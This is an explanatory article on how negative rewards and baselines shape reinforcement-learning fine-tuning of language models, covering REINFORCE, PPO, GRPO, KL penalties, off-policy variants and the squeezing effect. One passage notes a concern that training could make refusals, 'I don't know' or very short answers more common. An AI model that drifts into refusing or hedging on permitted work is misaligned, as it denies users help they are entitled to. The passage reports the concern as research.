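# Negative rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

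## What is a negative reward, and how does it change the model?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers sample answers from the model, score each one, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. A negative reward is a score below zero. Developers use negative rewards to discourage wrong answers and offensive text, but also more mundane problems, such as continuing a summary past the point where it should end.

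The usual algorithms compare each response's score with a reference value. They make the response more likely if its score is above the reference and less likely if it is below. A response with a score of zero, or even a positive score, can therefore be penalized.

### From a sampled response to a change in the weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible responses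 to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the goal of training as the average reward over the model's own outputs, and gloss it plainly: draw some sequences, reward the good ones, penalise the bad ones. The catch is that a human preference or a unit test is not a smooth function of the weights, so ordinary calculus cannot trace a path from the score back to the model. REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992, gets round this. For each sampled response the trainer computes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights so that this particular response becomes more likely as fast as possible. The trainer then multiplies that direction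 by a single number, the advantage, and averages over the batch:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the response to prompt $x_i$, $N$ is the number of responses and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The scorer can be anything, since only its number enters the formula. An advantage of 2 pushes twice as hard as an advantage of 1, and an advantage of −1 pushes equally hard in the opposite direction. *Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback writes the loss in one line of code and explains it as follows: "Positive advantage → increase probability. Negative → decrease."

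Unlike a positive advantage, which moves the model towards a specific text, a negative advantage moves it away from one without specifying a better one. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the probability that the penalised response loses goes to other responses, and the score doesn't determine which ones.

What remains is to explain where the advantage comes from. In the simplest case it is the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward of the batch. Suppose all rewards lie between 90 and 100. Without a baseline every sampled response gets an enormous push upwards, the bad ones included, and the useful part of the signal (the few points that separate good from bad) drowns in the accident of which responses the software happened to draw. Subtract 95 and the worse responses go down while the better ones go up. Oddly enough, the subtraction costs nothing on average. For any baseline $b$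 that does not depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0 .$$

Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can reduce its variance a good deal, which is why Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat this step as uncontroversial. But the expected gradient is an average over all the responses the model might produce. In any actual batch, the baseline determines which responses the update makes more likely and which it makes less likely.

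### Where the scores come from

Two kinds of scoring are most common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which developers train on human judgements. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a person picks the better of two summaries of the same post, and the reward model learns to predict the choice. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) publicly reproduced that project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then trained the first model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores.

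The training loss of such a reward model depends only on the difference between the preferred summary's score and the rejected one's, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. The zero point is therefore a convention that developers have to choose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the original language model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. Huang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. A score of −0.5 means "below the original model's average" under the first convention and "below the average human reference" under the second.

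Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The checker compares final answers for mathematics, and it may run tests for code or apply a parser for structured output. A common rule, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), awards 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, so no response receives a negative reward.

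### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Plain REINFORCE uses each response only once. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers prefer to take several update steps on the same batch. Data is on-policy if the current model generated it and off-policy if an older or different model did, so the batch becomes off-policy after the first step. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by the importance ratio $\rho_t$, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

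Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adds a brake. It maximises

$$\begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0,\\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

with $\varepsilon$ usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.50 at sampling time, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. If its advantage is negative, the push downwards stops once the probability has fallen below 0.40. If the advantage is positive, the push upwards stops above 0.60. (The formula leaves the opposite side open in each case, which gives penalised tokens a way past the brake.) The range is relative to the model that produced the batch, so each fresh batch starts again from a ratio of 1. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, the ratio never leaves 1 and the clipping never acts at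 all, as Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, point out.

PPO takes its baseline from another network, the value model, which estimates at every token how much reward the response will finally earn, so each token gets its own advantage. The value model also takes up memory. Lambert counts four networks in a typical PPO run for human feedback (the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model), and estimates that for a policy of 7 billion parameters their weights alone take up about 56 gigabytes.

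*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the value model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The clipping is the same as in PPO, but credit is assigned much more crudely. The usual version scores only the finished response, so every token in it receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. If a solution has nine correct steps and one wrong one, and receives a negative advantage, that advantage applies equally to the tokens in all ten steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but this requires a model that can judge individual steps.

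There is one more cost that most RLHF recipes include. Korbak and colleagues show that if expected reward is the only goal, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or on the few that tie for first place. That holds even when the reward is perfectly accurate. To prevent it, developers charge the model for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one training started from:

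$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL penalty. With this penalty, the best attainable policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. If two summaries start out equally likely and one scores a single point lower, the best policy makes the lower-scoring one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than the other, but its probability stays above zero.

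PPO implementations for language models commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so it isn't part of the advantage. Researchers often omit the penalty when training models for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their main experiments because training for complex reasoning may have to move the model far from where it started.

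### Where penalties come from

The fixed penalty is about as old as RLHF itself. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Because half-sentences are hard to judge, human labellers saw only continuations that ended at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model could produce text without a full stop in that window, and the reward model had not been trained on human judgements of such text. The team therefore overrode the reward model and gave every such continuation a fixed reward of −1. They did the same for summaries that lacked a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

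On a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, a reward of −1 is one standard deviation below the average reward for the starting model's outputs, so it is a poor score but not an especially harsh one.

Huang and colleagues use the same device and call it the "EOS trick", after the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Their reward model learns to score a summary only at that token, and its outputs at other positions are meaningless, though almost always negative. A summary without an end token therefore has no defined score, so the trick assigns it one, again −1. This also encourages the model to finish within the limit. However, a fixed −1 can be higher than the score of a finished summary. In one example they print, a reward model gave −3.42 to a fine-tuned model's complete, properly ended summary of a Reddit post. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets the reward for truncated responses to a large negative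 number such as −10, which makes this kind of inversion much less likely.

Long answers can be penalized for a related reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the length limit regularly cuts answers short, the reward model scores text unlike anything in its training data, and the scores become unpredictable. The book recommends taking a score only at the end token and penalizing the model for generating too long.

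The KL penalty is another source of negative rewards. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that in RLHF with PPO, only the end token receives the reward model's score, and all the other tokens receive just the KL part. A token gets a small negative reward if the model now gives it a higher probability than the reference model did, even in an excellent response, and a small positive reward if the probability is lower. On average these rewards add up to a negative total, which becomes more negative as the response gets longer. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that this could keep a model from learning to produce long chains of reasoning, and adds a separate reward for longer responses to compensate.

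Most penalties need no special rule. To discourage offensive or harmful text, developers can give it a low reward, which Korbak and colleagues describe as a frequent use of reinforcement learning on language models. In RLHF, the reward model gives even a mediocre answer a low score. In RLVR, a wrong answer fails the check, and so does a right answer in a format the parser cannot read.

### A negative reward is not a negative advantage

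The scores that Huang and colleagues report for that Reddit post can illustrate the difference between the two ideas. The human reference summary scored −1.66, the fine-tuned model's summary −3.42 and the untrained base model's rambling −6.72. If these three texts formed one GRPO group, their mean would be −3.93. The fine-tuned model's summary is above that mean, so training would make it more likely despite its negative reward. Adding a fourth text, the summary from the model after PPO, which scored 2.87, would raise the mean to −2.23. The fine-tuned model's summary would then be below the mean, and training would make it less likely even though its reward had not changed.

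The same thing happens with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model answers one mathematics problem eight times and gets two answers right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

Now let wrong answers score −1 instead of 0. The mean becomes −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866. A correct answer gets (1 + 0.5)/0.866 = +1.73, and a wrong answer gets (−1 + 0.5)/0.866 = −0.58. GRPO produces exactly the same update from both scales. The scheme without a single negative reward penalises six of the eight answers, and just as hard. (Other algorithms can react differently when all rewards shift or stretch.)

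Because deviations from a mean sum to zero, the total push up equals the total push down. Two correct answers pushed up by 1.73 each and six wrong ones pushed down by 0.58 each both total about 3.46. Bay and Yearick write the whole update for a group with right-or-wrong rewards as $g = \sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. GRPO therefore gives the move away from failures the same weight as the move towards successes.

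How hard a single wrong answer gets hit depends on how many others went wrong. The formula for the advantage gives these values for a group of eight:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
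| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A single wrong answer to a problem that the model nearly always solves receives a penalty almost seven times as large as a wrong answer to a problem that it nearly always gets wrong. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, none of them receives a penalty. Using recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are either all wrong or all right.

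PPO also gives below-average tokens negative advantages, whatever the reward scale, because it subtracts a baseline supplied by its value model and implementations usually standardise the advantages across the batch as well (as Huang and colleagues do). A developer who wants a run without penalties has to remove them deliberately, for example by discarding every response with a negative advantage.

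People disagree about whether that is desirable. One concern is that the updates could do harm. A penalty makes a text less likely without specifying what should replace it, and it penalizes the correct steps in a wrong answer as heavily as the mistake. Thousands of such updates might degrade the model or make the training run fail. A second concern is excess caution. If a refusal, an "I don't know" or a very short answer is penalized less often than a genuine attempt, training could make such responses more common for that reason alone. A third concern is lost exploration. Training of this kind can only reinforce responses the model happens to sample, and penalties that eliminate unusual approaches might also eliminate ones that would have worked later. Penalties could equally increase exploration by taking probability away from a frequent wrong answer and leaving more for everything else.

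## Does it matter whether a failure scores 0 or −1?

Scoring correct answers 0 and wrong ones −1, instead of 1 and 0, is the same as subtracting a baseline of 1 from every reward. This makes no difference in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and so cancels the shift. It can matter for an algorithm that multiplies each response's gradient by the raw reward. Even then, the expected update is the same as long as the model trains on its own samples, because the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero.

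*ABC* (2026) analyzes a two-armed bandit, a one-step problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options ("arms") and collects a reward. A single parameter controls $p$, the probability of choosing the right arm, and raising the parameter raises $p$. The table shows how much each draw changes the parameter. The middle row isn't in the paper but follows from the same calculation.

| Scores for right and wrong | Push after a right draw | Push after a wrong draw | Average push | Variance |
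|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | $1-p$ | 0 | $p(1-p)$ | $p(1-p)^3$ |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $p^3(1-p)$ |
| 1 and 0, minus a baseline of $p$ | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ |

At $p = 0.1$, the 1/0 scale gives a push of 0.9 on one draw in ten and nothing on the other nine. The 0/−1 scale gives a push of 0.1 on nine draws in ten, and drawing the right answer has no effect. With two arms this is harmless, because moving away from the wrong arm means moving towards the right one. But a language model can produce a huge number of wrong answers, and making one of them less likely leaves nearly all the others in place. The two scales still agree on average, but that average is over every response the model could give, whereas a trainer draws a few responses, changes the weights, and draws the next few from a slightly different model.

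### One problem, one answer at a time

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, simplified training to almost exactly this case. They trained on a single mathematics problem, sampled one answer per round, and used the raw reward as the multiplier, with no baseline. They used three small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) and OLMo 2 (1 billion).

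With rewards of 1 and 0 the method worked surprisingly well. On one grade-school problem, Llama went from about 10% correct to 100% in around 200 rounds. Its accuracy on the test set of MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, rose from about 2% to about 40%. (A jump that large after practice on one problem probably includes learning to present answers in a form that the checker accepts.)

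Then they changed only the rewards, to 0 and −1. Llama and Qwen both failed to learn even the one training problem. The average reward fluctuated near −1, so nearly every answer was wrong, and test accuracy fell in almost every run.

This is strong evidence about a very unusual set-up. With one answer per round, nothing averages out the noise, and a model that starts at 10% correct is initially pushed away from the answer it just wrote in nine rounds out of ten. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. Hu and colleagues didn't try the 0/−1 scale with a lower learning rate or a larger batch, either of which might have made it work. GRPO would have removed the difference between the scales.

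Another of their experiments suggests that the missing reinforcement caused more of the trouble than the penalties did. They sampled four answers per round, computed GRPO advantages, and updated the model on the first answer only. A wrong first answer now received a penalty whenever at least one of the other three was right. The runs became more erratic, but the models still learned.

Training on the 1/0 scale could lower test accuracy. When Hu and colleagues used this scale to train a model on a problem it solved less than 5% of the time, training accuracy still reached 100% (after about 400 rounds for Llama), but test accuracy then fell below its starting level. With GRPO advantages, which include penalties, test accuracy did not fall this way in two of the five Llama runs and three of the five Qwen runs. OLMo learned its training problems on the 1/0 scale but did not improve on the test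 set.

### Committing early or keeping options open

In the setting of the table above, subtracting the expected reward as a baseline increases the variance once $p$ exceeds two thirds, and at $p = 0.9$ it does so by a factor of 64. This casts doubt on the usual textbook advice, which recommends a baseline because it reduces variance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls the expected reward the best choice.

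*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that variance alone can't explain how a baseline affects learning. The paper takes a bandit whose three arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and computes the baseline that minimises the variance of the update. Raising or lowering that baseline by 0.5 increases the variance by the same amount, so any difference in learning between the two must have another cause.

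With the lower baseline, the learner quickly settled on one arm, sometimes the one that pays 0.7. With the higher baseline it learned more slowly, but all fifteen runs ended on the best arm. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so whichever arm the learner draws becomes more likely to be drawn again, and a mediocre choice reinforces itself. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the learner keeps moving away from the arm it has just drawn and trying others.

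They measured how often a policy gets stuck on the wrong arm of a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0. A baseline of −1 turns these into advantages of 2 and 1, so even the wrong arm gets reinforced. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs got stuck, with larger steps doing worse. They also proved that with three arms, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards always leads to the right one, despite its higher variance. Under that baseline, only the best arm has a positive advantage.

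These results come from the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that takes bigger steps when it draws an unlikely arm. With two arms, plain REINFORCE eventually finds the right one, though Chung and colleagues saw it stay near the wrong one for a long time. They found the same pattern in a small maze with three goals, where the lowest baseline left the learner unable to reach any goal. The highest baselines gave better returns, but the learner never quite settled on the best route. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proved that subtracting the expected reward lets the natural policy gradient reach the best policy. This baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, and the variance stays unbounded with or without it.

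On this theory, the 0/−1 scale should have been fine, because in the two-armed bandit drawing the right arm would change nothing and drawing the wrong arm would always help. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in language models. One likely reason is the number of wrong answers a language model can give. Another is that each arm of a bandit has its own parameter, whereas a language model produces all its text with the same weights, so making one bad answer less likely can disturb good ones.

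### When the samples come from an older model

So far the scales have at least agreed on average. That agreement depends on the model training on its own current samples. Suppose the responses come from some other distribution $\mu$, such as last week's version of the model. Then the expected gradient of the log-probability is no longer zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;=\; -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

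The right-hand side is the direction that brings the current model closer to $\mu$. Adding a constant to every reward adds a multiple of this direction to the update, so the constant now changes what the model learns. Weighting every response by its full importance ratio would bring the constant's expected contribution back to zero, but would make the updates much noisier.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, worked out the consequences for REINFORCE without importance ratios. Their Proposition 3.1 splits the loss into four parts:

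$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = C + R^{+}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+}\|\pi) - R^{-}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{-}\|\pi) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the old model's distribution restricted to responses with positive reward and weighted by that reward, $\mu^{-}$ is the counterpart for negative rewards, $R^{+}$ and $R^{-}$ measure how much of each there is, $c$ is the baseline, and $C$ doesn't depend on the model. Training lowers the loss, so it pulls the model towards the old successes and pushes it away from the old failures. A negative $c$ also pulls the model towards everything the old model wrote, good or bad, while a positive $c$ pushes it away.

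With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the model learns only from successes, by imitating the old correct answers. If the rewards are 0 and −1 instead, training only lowers the probability of failures, and it has no natural end point because the loss keeps falling as the probability of an old failure approaches zero. Subtracting a baseline of −1 changes these rewards back to 1 and 0, which makes training stable, but Le Roux and colleagues point out that the model then learns nothing from the failures.

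They therefore use the baseline to set the effective mix of successes and failures. Suppose half the responses in a dataset are correct and the rewards are 1 and −1. A baseline of 0.8 gives correct answers a weight of 0.2 and wrong ones a weight of 1.8, as if only 10% of the data were correct. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, accuracy on both grade-school and competition mathematics peaked when the effective share of correct answers was about 10 to 20%. On the grade-school problems, accuracy dropped markedly when that share exceeded 50%.

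### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend, by contrast, giving more weight to successes. They argue that a model can learn from its own mistakes but has less to learn from another model's mistakes, which it might never have made. Their algorithm keeps plain REINFORCE on old data and shifts the weight toward successes by lowering the baseline, here written $V$.

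They proved where such training ends up if it continues long enough on fixed data, for a model that has a separate logit for every response. Write $V^\mu$ for the old model's average reward. If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the final probability of a response $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)\,(r(y)-V) - \tau\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response survives if the old model produced it often enough and its reward was far enough above the baseline. Take an old model that gives a wrong answer half the time, correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 20% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. Its average reward is 0.5, and the formula gives these results:

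| Baseline $V$ | Wrong answer | Correct answer A | Correct answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The last row uses the theorem's separate rule for $V = V^\mu$.) Raising the baseline first removes the wrong answer and then starts to remove variety among the correct ones. B is as good as A but disappears because the old model produced it less often. When the baseline is above the average reward, the outcome also depends on where the model starts. The 0/−1 scale amounts to setting $V = 1$. In that case, the theorem allows even a wrong answer to end up with all the probability, if there are other wrong answers and the model starts close enough to always giving that one.

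Losing B does no harm in this example, but when rewards vary, the policy may lose the best option. Arnal and colleagues simulated a bandit with 100 arms in which the old policy's average reward was about 0.54. When the baseline was at or above that average, the final policy used a single arm, which was not the best one. They then repeated the process 40 times, each time sampling from the previous round's policy. Baselines of 0.5 or less led to better policies than 0.525 or 0.54, and policies trained with baselines at or above the average never recovered from the first round.

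The experiments with language models show a similar sharp threshold. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1. They sampled eight answers per problem from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 steps, and set the baseline to the group's mean reward plus an offset $\delta V$. With negative offsets, training accuracy improved as the offset approached zero. With offsets of zero or above, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed, sooner with larger offsets. In a direct comparison using Llama, all seven runs with an offset of 0 collapsed, while training was more stable with an offset of −0.1.

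The recommended offset is about −0.1. For a group with two correct answers out of eight, this raises the advantage of a correct answer from 1.5 to 1.6 and that of a wrong answer from −0.5 to −0.4. But if all eight answers are wrong, the mean is −1 and the baseline is −1.1, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.1 and training makes it slightly more likely.

Later papers disagree about the sign, so anyone who takes the number from one of them should check it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) subtracts a positive constant from the mean, which agrees with the original. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds the constant to the mean and gives the recommended value as 0.01. Taken literally, that puts the baseline above the mean, on the side where Arnal and colleagues saw runs collapse.

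Their advice to play down failures seems to contradict Le Roux and colleagues' finding that the best mix is 80 to 90% failures, but the two algorithms handle failures differently. Le Roux and colleagues shrink the update from a penalised response as the current model becomes less likely to produce it. Asymmetric REINFORCE does not, so it relies on the lower baseline for protection instead.

Later analyses explain that protection much as Proposition 3.1 does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* splits the modified update into ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that trains the model to imitate the older model's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise interprets the offset as supervised fine-tuning towards the old model, which keeps the new model from straying beyond what the data cover. It adds that the group mean is the right baseline for off-policy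 losses derived from a KL-penalised objective. The collapse at an offset of zero is therefore a result about REINFORCE without a KL penalty. Arnal and colleagues leave KL penalties and importance ratios to future work.

*ASymPO* (2026) describes another way the mean can fail on old data. The advantages in a group still sum to zero, but each one multiplies a log-probability under the current model. If the penalised responses have become much less likely than the reinforced ones, their log-probabilities are larger in magnitude, so their terms outweigh the others in the loss and training can become unstable.

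Evidence for the lower baseline is mixed. Arnal and colleagues found that models learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with it than with GRPO on their stale data, but they say the comparison needs further testing. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, in one off-policy setting, Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE did better on four of them, including MATH (79.2% against 70.2%), but GRPO did better on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems, by up to 4.5 points.

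### Samples chosen because they are bad

Some training methods search for failures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses a limit of ordinary training, which directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses and so gets fewer corrections. A failure that occurs once in a million responses may never come up in training, yet it will occur often in a product that answers billions of queries.

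Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce low-reward responses that the model being fine-tuned might still give. Each update combines ordinary REINFORCE on the fine-tuned model's own samples with a term that lowers the probability of those low-reward responses. In a toy test, a small model completed the prompt "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE reduced that probability quickly at first and then barely at all. RePULSe reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

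In larger tests, on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very bad responses, even though it updated the main model half as many times because the second model used the other half of the samples. Zhao and colleagues caution that this advantage probably depends on training the main model almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which slow convergence, ordinary methods that used all their samples for updates did much better than RePULSe.

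RePULSe gives every bad sample the same downward weight, without subtracting a baseline. Subtracting the usual baseline, the mean reward, could make some bad responses more likely. In the smaller model's tests, Zhao and colleagues counted any response with a reward below −5 as bad. Suppose the second model produces three responses with rewards of −5.5, −6 and −6.5. Subtracting their mean of −6 gives the first response an advantage of +0.5, so training would make that bad response more likely because the other two are worse. A baseline at the threshold of −5 would avoid this problem, since all three advantages would be negative.

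## What happens to the other outputs when one is made less likely?

Penalising a response lowers its probability, so other responses must gain probability. A language model writes one token at a time, so this shift is easiest to follow in a single choice of token, where the softmax determines exactly how the lost probability is redistributed.

Let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$ and $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ its probability. The log-probability of the sampled token $y$ is then $z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

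$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} 1-p_y & \text{if } k = y,\\ -p_k & \text{if } k \neq y. \end{cases}$$

The trainer multiplies the gradient of the penalised token's log-probability with respect to the logits by the advantage and the step size. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the penalised token's logit falls by $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is its probability, and every other token's logit rises by that token's own probability. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.60 therefore rises twelve times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.05, whether or not the more likely token would be a good choice.

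A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because a token's softmax probability also depends on all the other logits. The table shows the effect of one such penalty on four tokens. Its last column gives the entropy in nats, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
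| After penalising D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| After penalising B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| After penalising A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.15 |

Penalising D, the least likely token, raises the probability of only A, the most likely one. A gains about 0.11, but D started at just 0.05, so most of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not penalised. Penalising A instead raises the probability of all three other tokens and spreads the distribution out.

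When the trainer penalises $y$ with a small step, another token $k$ gains probability if $p_k + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$. In the example the right-hand side is 0.435. If $y$ is A, which has probability 0.60, every other token gains. If $y$ is D, only A gains, because a token then needs a probability above 0.385.

These shifts cancel out on average if every sampled token receives the same penalty, because the model samples A far more often than D. This is the zero average described in the discussion of baselines. A shift lasts only if some tokens receive larger penalties than others, as they do when the trainer is trying to teach the model something.

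### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the shift of probability towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove that when a single update penalises one option in a softmax classifier with fixed input features, that option becomes less likely and the most likely of the remaining options becomes more likely. What happens to the rest depends on the distribution. If it is flat, all the remaining options gain equally, but if one option dominates, all the others become less likely. Squeezing is also stronger when the penalised option was already unlikely, and larger steps amplify all these trends.

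In one example, a classifier has 50 classes and is fairly confident in classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. Class 42 had almost no probability to lose, but the push on the penalised class's logit is $1-p_y$, which is largest when that class's probability, $p_y$, is near zero.

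A model's own samples come mostly from the options it considers likely. Responses from another model or a human often do not, so squeezing should be worst in off-policy training. Ren and Sutherland tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), without a reward model. Its loss is

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

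Only the gap between the two responses matters. Both can become less likely while the loss improves, provided that the rejected one falls faster.

In models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Ren and Sutherland found that DPO on ready-made pairs eventually lowered the probability of almost everything they tracked: the preferred responses, the rejected ones, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. They also measured the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the lost probability was moving to the top-ranked tokens, which don't necessarily form a good answer together. They suggest that this may be why some models start repeating phrases after such training.

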